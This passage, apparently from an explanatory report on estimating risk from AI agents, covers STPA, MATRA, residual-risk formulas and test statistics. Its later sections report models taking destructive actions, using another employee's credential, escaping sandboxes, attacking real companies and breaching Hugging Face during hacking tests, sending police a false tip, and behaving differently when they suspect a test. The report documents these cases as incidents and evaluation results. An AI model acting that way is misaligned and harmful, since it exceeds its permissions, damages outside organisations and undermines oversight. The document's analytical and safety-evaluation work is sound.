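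Whether the agent itself failed by mentioning the appointment depends on what the developer specified, even if a sensible agent would not have done so. Doshi and colleagues point out that machine-learning components lack explicit specifications, which makes errors from their interactions harder to predict. If nobody wrote down that the agent must keep other events private, it would pass a test against its specification. STPA leads the analyst to write the missing rule.

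Doshi and colleagues then translate the rules into restrictions that software outside the agent can enforce. Private data may not flow into an email to someone who lacks access to it, and the agent must email every attendee after each change. Some actions go ahead automatically, while doubtful ones require the user's confirmation. They checked a formal model of this design with software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the restrictions were absent, but found none when they were in place. The restricted agent could still move a meeting and notify people.

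That result applies to the model and the tools in it, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the system. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so if the calendar wrongly marks the appointment as public, the software will let it through.

### Several agents that each do their job

Hong and colleagues' own example, an app that recommends hiking trails, can cause harm in a similar way. The app searches a database for trails that match the user's request. One hazard they identified is that it "recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". A user could walk into a storm even if the database is accurate and the trail matches the request perfectly.

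A system with several agents has more of these interactions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together. In one of their invented examples, a retailer has three agents. One forecasts that a social media trend will raise demand for retro games consoles by 300% and tells the other two. The purchasing agent places huge orders, assuming that prices will stay the same. The pricing agent raises prices by 250% to profit from the demand, and customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive.

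Each agent acted sensibly on the same correct forecast. On an STPA map, the purchasing and pricing agents would appear side by side, both affecting sales, with no line between them. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers arranged like this can make wrong assumptions about each other's actions. An analyst asking when a price rise would be unsafe could then write "when a large order was based on the old price", and would see that the pricing agent receives no information about the order.

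In another of their examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. A communications agent takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout. In STPA terms, the communications agent received feedback and formed the wrong process model from it. Testing either agent alone would probably miss this mismatch, because each uses the word as is normal in its field.

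*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

### How complete is the result?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. Leveson created STPA, so a test by other researchers is useful.

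In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in STPA, fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis. Working in groups of seven, the students identified safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once, each time on a different system.

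| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 min |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | 33% | 60% | 94 min |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 min |

STPA produced the most requirements, nearly twice as many as fault trees, but it was also the slowest method, taking about a third longer than fault trees. This contradicts the claim that STPA costs less. The groups had two hours for each task, so those using STPA may have stopped because they ran out of time.

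The first column adds up to 100%, so it seems to divide the reported requirements among the three methods. It shows which method found the most requirements, but not how many all three missed. The second column shows that even with STPA, the students missed 30% of the types of requirement that at least one method found. The students had little experience of safety analysis and none of the systems was an AI agent, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agents.

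Leveson and Thomas also call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that any unsafe command must fit one of the four. An analyst can still miss a command, a situation in which a command is unsafe, or a loss. For example, an analyst who leaves the backups off the map of the dental practice will never consider when deleting one is unsafe.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which let others check an analyst's judgements but do not remove them. MATRA has the same weakness, since two analysts with the same catalogues could still draw different maps. Van hamme and colleagues' single case study cannot show how much the analysts' trees would differ.

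### The labour involved

STPA produces a lot of material. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those can have four types of loss scenario:

$$20 \times 4 = 80, \qquad 80 \times 4 = 320$$

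By the same count, the calendar agent, which can only change events and send email, has up to 8 unsafe control actions and 32 scenarios. One person could go through those in a day or two. The list would be much longer for a general-purpose agent that can run any command.

Hong and colleagues identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for their trail app. They merged the hazards into 50 and designed controls for three of those. They acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable and that, without technical support, it can feel like bureaucratic paperwork.

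They had used a language model, GPT-4o, which went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Listing hazards this way is cheap, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which at most about half of a model's STPA output was correct. At that rate, an engineer would have to read all 320 scenarios to throw out 160 or more. These studies used older models, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

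Some problems with automation remain even with better models. Hong and colleagues worry that developers without safety training will accept a superficial analysis because it looks thorough. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to automated analysis tools and finds hazards in the software around the model. For example, someone could tamper with the system description and steer the analysis, or the tool could email a report with unresolved errors.

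MATRA limits the work in advance by having the analyst drop threat sources that have no credible motive or access, drop routes the system doesn't allow, and build trees only for the worst impacts. The last step saved little work for the booking service, because only one of the nine scenarios was rated below High.

### What the analyst has to think of

MATRA relies heavily on catalogues of attacks that researchers have already found, so an analyst can include a technique they have never heard of. This works well for anticipating attacks, because attackers tend to reuse what works. It helps less with accidents, because a general catalogue can list "the model makes a mistake" but not which mistakes would be serious at a particular business.

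STPA gives the analyst a question to answer about every command. Hong and colleagues write that without the systematic procedure they would not have anticipated many of their hazards, including the trails in dangerous conditions. But the answer often depends on local knowledge. If asked when it would be wrong to delete a duplicate, the receptionist at the dental practice would immediately think of the two John Evanses, while an outside consultant might think only of a patient who had moved house.

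An STPA analyst can rank unsafe commands by the losses they lead to, but not by likelihood, because Leveson and Thomas want every unsafe command listed even if a safeguard already exists. A complete list is sensible during design, when safeguards may turn out not to work, but it does little to help a developer with a week left before release choose what to fix. MATRA, by contrast, provides a rough ranking and shows which barrier would change it.

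For a small agent, a developer could reasonably use both STPA and MATRA. The developer could check every tool that can change or send something against STPA's four kinds of unsafe command, which would add accidents and interactions that no catalogue contains, and then put the worst of them into MATRA's trees. Either method would have found the faulty cancellation command. The email about the medical appointment would be easier to find with STPA, since it involves no attack and the agent completed its task.

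## Estimating how likely and how harmful a path is

Tracing failure paths usually reveals more than a developer can fix before release, so the developer needs to know which are the most dangerous. In safety engineering, the risk of a path combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an analyst accounts for the existing barriers.

In the fault tree for a clean-up job like the dental practice's, the agent issues a wrong deletion in one job in 100, but the barriers limit permanent loss to about one job in 700. If losing a patient's history costs the practice £7,000, the risk is £70 per job without the barriers, and the residual risk with them is about £10 per job.

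Those numbers are fictional. For a real system, the likelihood can come from an expert's rating, a mathematical model, or a count of how often an agent fails in tests.

### Expert ratings

Touzet and colleagues call a rating semi-quantitative if it attaches numbers to verbal categories. Their example is the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. MATRA's scores from 1 to 9 are also semi-quantitative, so a path that scores 6 is worse than one that scores 3, but not necessarily twice as bad.

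Other ratings use words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe, pervasive misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend) that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". The report supports this rating with four narrower claims, which draw on evidence such as Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. None of the four is rated more strongly than "unlikely".

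Several fairly good reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. If a model could hide its aims from every kind of check, all four claims could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic rates its safeguards separately and judges that they would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it already knows about. Its overall rating is therefore of the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

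In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that such assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes". In this view, Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by overall impression whether a new model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but wants to know how high a number in the biology tests would have changed the answer. Without such a number, outsiders who disagree with the rating cannot show that it is wrong.

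### A formula for one path

Karim and colleagues try to replace some of this judgement with calculation. For each failure path, they multiply five factors and divide by a sixth:

$$\text{residual risk} = \frac{F \times R_i \times E \times S \times A}{K}$$

- $F$ is frequency, or how often the threat arises.
- $R_i$ is reachability, or how exposed the path is to the threat.
- $E$ is exploitability, or how feasible the attack is once it gets that far.
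- $S$ is the severity of the final outcome.
- $A$ is amplification, or how much the harm widens as it spreads from layer to layer.
- $K$ is the effectiveness of the controls, which are the barriers on the path.

Severity covers only the harm at the end of the path, because adding up the harm at every step would count the same damage several times. Anything that makes harm more likely or worse goes in the numerator, and anything that makes an attack harder or recovery faster goes into $K$. For example, a read-only key should raise $K$ but not change reachability, or it would be counted twice.

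$K$ compares the chance that the path ends in catastrophe within a fixed time, without the controls and with them:

$$K = \frac{P(\text{catastrophe without the controls})}{P(\text{catastrophe with the controls})}$$

If $K$ is 1, the controls don't reduce the chance of catastrophe, and if it is 2, they halve it. For the clean-up job, where the catastrophe is permanent loss, $K$ is 0.01 divided by 0.0014, or about 7. If the agent's key also opens the backups, the chance of permanent loss rises to 0.005 and $K$ falls to 2.

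Karim and colleagues get the two probabilities from a Markov model. The system is in one of a few states, such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic, and jumps between them at random. Each jump has its own rate, which depends only on the current state. The system cannot leave the catastrophic state. Controls change the rates, for instance by making detection faster. From these rates, the model gives the probability that the system has reached the catastrophic state by the end of the period.

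### The robot and the bank

Karim and colleagues apply the formula to their two example paths, the warehouse robot that fails to stop and the bank's agent that processes loan documents. In each path, a fault enters at the first layer, and the model covers the next 0.75 seconds.

| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without controls | about 0.77 | about 0.30 |
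| Chance of catastrophe with controls | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| Control effectiveness, $K$ | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Severity × amplification | 2,970,000 | 1,125,000 |
| Residual risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |

The top row is the product of the two below it (1.527 × 0.506 is about 0.77). The controls therefore prevent about a third of the robot's catastrophes and a quarter of the bank's.

Karim and colleagues write that they have not calibrated the scores to any real loss, such as pounds or injuries, and that readers should use them only for comparison. The scores have seven digits but are not that precise. When the researchers varied the inputs over 5,000 simulated runs, the robot's average score was about 2.6 million, but one run in 20 scored above 6.8 million.

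Even the comparison between the two cases contains little information, because nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from severity and amplification, two inputs that the researchers chose. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank's, and the product of its severity and amplification is 2.64 times the bank's. The rest of the formula, including everything the Markov model produced, comes to 0.863 for the robot and 0.859 for the bank.

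This is odd, because the robot is more than twice as likely as the bank to end in catastrophe. It happens because only the ratio $K$ enters the formula. Controls that cut the chance from 0.77 to 0.506 have the same $K$ as controls that cut it from 0.0077 to 0.00506. The difference in likelihood has to come from frequency, reachability and exploitability, which the Markov model does not calculate.

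The formula is more useful for comparing versions of one system, where the severity stays the same. Karim and colleagues weakened each kind of control in turn. The robot's score rose most when response or detection was weak, and the bank's when detection was weak. If the rates in the model are realistic, the bank should improve detection first.

### How far to trust the scores

Karim and colleagues present $K$ as derived from the system's behaviour "rather than assigned as an informal score". But $K$ depends on the rates in the Markov model, and experts still assign those values. Karim and colleagues leave measuring them to future work, so their method moves the expert judgement from $K$ to the rates. This is still some progress, because nobody can observe $K$ directly, but a company can time how long its staff take to notice a wrong deletion.

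The paper also proves a "composition theorem". If each factor has a well-defined value for a valid path, and the controls give a well-defined $K$, then the path has a well-defined risk score, and the same formula applies to a robot and a bank. The proof mostly consists of putting the values into the formula. The theorem guarantees that an analyst who supplies these values will get a score, but not that the score will be accurate. For example, if an expert overestimates the frequency tenfold, the score will be ten times too high.

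The choice of period matters too. Three quarters of a second makes sense for a robot that is about to hit something, but the bank's path includes a review that comes too late, and a person can't review a loan application in that time. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that 0.75 seconds covers only a short part of the bank's work. They add a separate penalty for time a system spends in a degraded state that nobody can observe. The penalty is negligible in both examples, but in their simulations of a 12-hour hospital shift it became the largest part of the score.

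$K$ also depends on the length of the period. If controls halve the rate of catastrophes from two an hour to one an hour, $K$ is about 2 over a minute. Over three hours, a catastrophe is very likely either way (99.8% without the controls and 95% with them), so $K$ is only 1.05 and the same controls look almost useless. Two values of $K$ are comparable only if both the periods and the underlying rates are similar.

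### Anthropic's tests of destructive actions

Testing an agent directly reduces the guesswork. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April, reports two tests of destructive actions.

In one test, the model takes over a half-finished task that is difficult to complete without side effects, with little time and no one to ask for guidance. It fails if it takes a destructive action without authorisation, or if it gives up without properly looking for a safe solution. Counting giving up as a failure makes sense, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing every task. A second model simulates the results of the tested model's commands, so nothing real is at risk.

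Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5% of the time, a combined failure rate of 0.8%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, reports combined rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

For the other test, Anthropic collected records of internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each record just before the destructive step and had the model being tested choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action in 18% to 25% of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 40% to 48%.

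The same model has a destructive rate of 0.3% in one test and about 20% in the other. The figures are consistent because every case in the second test starts from a point where a model has already gone wrong once. The second test is good for comparing models, but it greatly overstates how often they would do damage in an ordinary session.

### Results for later models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a new version of the test with resumed sessions. The model could now take up to eight actions, and a judge model rated the results on scales from 0 to 10. These ratings can't be compared with the 0.3% for Mythos Preview.

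Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but its destructive actions tended to have a larger impact, such as changing a shared database rather than code on one machine. A failure rate alone would not have shown this difference. Anthropic kept severity separate from likelihood by rating the scale of the impact only in runs that contained a destructive action. Both models were more destructive than Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an "apparent regression" in this respect.

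The same system card describes an automated audit in which Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but security rules blocked the tool it needed. The model found another employee's credential, noted in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway.

Anthropic later measured similar behaviour in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. In the November results, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

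| Test | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting task, simulated tools (destructive or ineffective) | Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| | Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| Session resumed just before a destructive step | Opus 4.6 | 40–48% |
| | Mythos Preview | 18–25% |
| Weakened sandbox | Mythos 5 | 39% |
| | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The table's figures are comparable only within the same test. Mythos Preview's 0.8% and Mythos 5's 39% come from different tests, so they don't show that the newer model was nearly fifty times worse.

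### Using a measured rate in a path

A measured rate usually covers only one step of a path. Touzet and colleagues make this point about tests of what models are capable of, whose scores they describe as inputs to a risk model and not its output. To estimate the chance of harm from a destructive shortcut, an analyst also needs to know how often the tempting situation arises and how often the barriers fail:

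$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{destructive action} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{barriers fail} \mid \text{destructive action})$$

Suppose an agent meets such a situation in one job in 20, and the barriers fail 28% of the time. With the 0.3% from Anthropic's first test, the result is

$$0.05 \times 0.003 \times 0.28 = 0.000042$$

or about one job in 24,000. With a rate of 20% from the resumed sessions, it would be one job in 360. That second figure would be a mistake, because agents find themselves at the brink of a known error much less often than once in 20 jobs. An analyst who uses the 20% has to pair it with the frequency of that rarer situation.

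The 0.3% also applies only to certain mistakes. The dental practice's agent confused two patients rather than taking a shortcut. A model could get a perfect score on Anthropic's test and still confuse patients as often as before.

### When no run fails

Suppose a developer runs an agent 150 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{150}$. At a failure rate of 2%, it is about 5%:

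$$(1 - 0.02)^{150} \approx 0.05$$

At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 2%, but not 1% or 1.5%. At a 2% failure rate, an agent that did 1,000 jobs a month would fail about 20 times. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Even this assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer wrote ten scenarios and ran each one 15 times, the 150 runs would provide good evidence about those ten scenarios but much less about other scenarios.

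Small rates are uncertain for the same reason. If a model fails three times in 1,000 runs, its measured failure rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%.

A lower failure rate does not guarantee fewer incidents either. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was less often reckless in its use of tools than earlier models, yet Anthropic recorded more incidents. It attributes the increase mainly to people using the model for more tasks, and partly to worse behaviour in early versions. If a developer cuts an agent's failure rate to a tenth and customers then give it twenty times as much work, the number of failures doubles.

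### Choosing what to divide by

A failure rate also depends on the unit being counted. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long session can contain hundreds, so the rate per session would be higher.

The effect can be much larger when developers search their records for rare events. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had found them by searching about 141,000 records, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That search missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as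 severe.

Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but the models were no safer. All four cases came from tests in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. The initial scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of the 481 million records, so in most of the rest the model probably could not reach an outside system. The larger search is good evidence that Anthropic did not overlook many similar cases, but its rate is a poor guide to what a model would do once online.

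### Test settings and real use

The setting can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

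In the Mythos 5 system card, by contrast, Anthropic flagged only 1% to 2% of coding sessions as destructive. The two figures measure different behaviour in different circumstances. The Mythos 5 figure is more useful to a company that wants an agent to edit code, while the earlier figure is more useful to one that wants an agent to probe networks for weaknesses. Neither test includes a company's own permissions and backups, so both companies would still have to estimate how often those barriers fail.

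### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it can distinguish a test from real use. AISI gave Mythos 5 pairs of records, one from real use and one an artificial copy. It identified the real one 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview and 50% for guessing. Yet in AISI's main test, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. The absence of such comments is therefore weak evidence that a model is treating a situation as real, and AISI warned that good results might not reflect how the model behaves in real use.

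For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked for signs of suspicion inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of the records from one audit. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

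A rough calculation shows why that estimate matters. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that it suspected one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57%, so the rate when the model suspects nothing is

$$\frac{0.031}{0.57} \approx 0.054$$

or 5.4%, which is still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. But a weakened sandbox with credentials within reach may look more suspicious than an average test. If the model suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios, the rate would be 31%, and most of the apparent improvement could disappear. The 39% might need a similar correction.

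Suspecting that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Fable 5 run a simulated vending machine business. (Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards.) The model reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were simulated. If it would have paid a real customer, the test overstates its misbehaviour.

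That is reassuring only if the model can tell a simulation from reality. Anthropic explains that in the four cases of unauthorised access, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the systems it entered were real.

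## Reconstructing paths after real incidents

Before an incident, an analyst has to guess which mistakes might happen and how often. Afterwards, the logs usually show how the harm occurred. The investigator follows the path step by step and asks at each point whether a barrier was missing, failed, or gave a warning that people ignored. Each answer leads to a different repair. If the dental practice had no backup, it should set one up. If staff had dismissed a warning that the backup was broken, a second warning might not help.

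Knowing how an incident ended also makes the path to it look more obvious than it was, an error called hindsight bias. Suppose a security team gets 200 similar alerts a month, and one of them comes shortly before a break-in. That alert looks like a clear warning afterwards, even though it looked like the other 199 when it arrived. A fair investigator therefore asks what staff knew at the time and how often similar alerts had been false alarms.

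### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it.

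The models were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

On 8 July, the models left their test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI's technical report shows what its staff saw and decided before and after that date:

| Date | Warning or event | What people did |
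|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July incident remain unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of a shared service | They take the service offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it |
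| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | The models break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI | Staff investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials | It contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |
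| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer. When OpenAI got in touch about the stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

### The decision of 27 June

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could".

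The on-call staff's response is partly defensible. They were looking at a hacking test, so they had reason to expect activity that looked like hacking, and the alert concerned OpenAI's own network. To judge them fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

But they had more than an alert. They had found that agents were using a shared service as a message board and a way to move around the network, neither of which was part of the test. Another team had seen forbidden internet access a month before. Yet the leaders who responded on 5 July did not know about the message board. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because OpenAI already had the information and should have passed it to the people making the decision.

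Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the agents were back on the internet one day after the tests resumed. A pause in June would have helped only if staff had used it to find out why the agents were behaving this way.

OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors in its investigation better at finding this kind of behaviour. Monitors tuned this way should do better on that incident than on future ones, which may look different.

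Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it excludes the May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the response of 5 July. The groups could therefore examine how the agents behaved in the days before and during the break-in, but not the main human decisions.

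METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove a model's behaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced them.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made them public on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. The wider search described earlier confirmed a fourth incident.

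All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the models connected. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search.

- In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A set-up error stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into an outsider's machine.
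- Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and in at least one it deleted a user's account.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in less than an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
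- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It broke into a real company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic lists several barriers that could have helped: checking every connection before the tests, watching the logs during them, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Of the affected organisations, Anthropic had reached two by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

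### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The models had been told there was no internet, so they arguably had good reason to think real systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

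The new verdict is based partly on replays, in which researchers resumed a recorded run just before a harmful step, changed one thing in the record and let the model continue. If the model then behaved differently, what they had changed probably mattered.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the run without its context, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It was therefore able to recognise such evidence, but had usually explained it away or not addressed whether the systems were real.

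The researchers then strengthened the signs that the target was real. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. After an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

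Reminders of the task's limits also worked, but they wore off quickly. A reminder immediately before the harmful step stopped the model 90% of the time, but this fell to 40% when the model took three steps in between.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only.

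The research model's case shows the danger of drawing conclusions from a single run. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when they gave it a proper way to quit soon after its target disappeared, it abandoned the task in every replay.

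Anthropic named two faults in the models' judgement. One is biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, where it keeps pursuing a task even though this could do harm.

### Replication rates

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran several models through them from the beginning to see how often the models would go wrong unaided. In one simulation, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into another company's system or deceiving a person. In a second simulation, models had coding tasks they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

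| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5, but in the first column they did no better than the older Opus 4.7. The figures are therefore evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, not that models improve steadily.

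The rates are probably higher than in a real test, because the software that ran the scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only when they concluded that the situation was fake. They were right here, but the models in the real incidents had reached the same conclusion by mistake.

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks did in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating in training can make such attacks more likely.

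### A false tip to the police

None of the incidents described so far happened during ordinary browsing. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

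The best-known case involves an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the false tip for more than two months. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but that was luck, because Anthropic's own barriers had not stopped the tip.

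A tip line accepts messages from anyone, so the model did not have to break into anything, and an intrusion alarm would have had nothing to detect. A rule against submitting forms on live websites would have prevented the tip, and reviewing the logs promptly would have let Anthropic warn the police within days.

### Containment or judgement?

On one view, the hacking incidents were ordinary containment failures, because a model that is told to hack will hack, and the people running the test have to contain it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes this view of Anthropic's cases, saying that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". CERT-In reached a similar verdict on the weaknesses in the Indian incidents. The models also don't seem to have been malicious. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account,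 as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The laboratories also blame the models' behaviour. The behaviours OpenAI lists include cheating, refusing to give up on impossible tasks and adopting goals from other agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

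A fault tree can help to test whether both causes were necessary:

```
A model harms outsiders during a test
AND
 ├─ real systems are within reach
 │   OR
 │    ├─ someone connects the test by mistake    (Anthropic)
 │    ├─ someone connects it on purpose          (AISI)
 │    └─ the model finds a way out               (OpenAI)
 ├─ the model acts against those systems
 └─ nobody stops it in time
```

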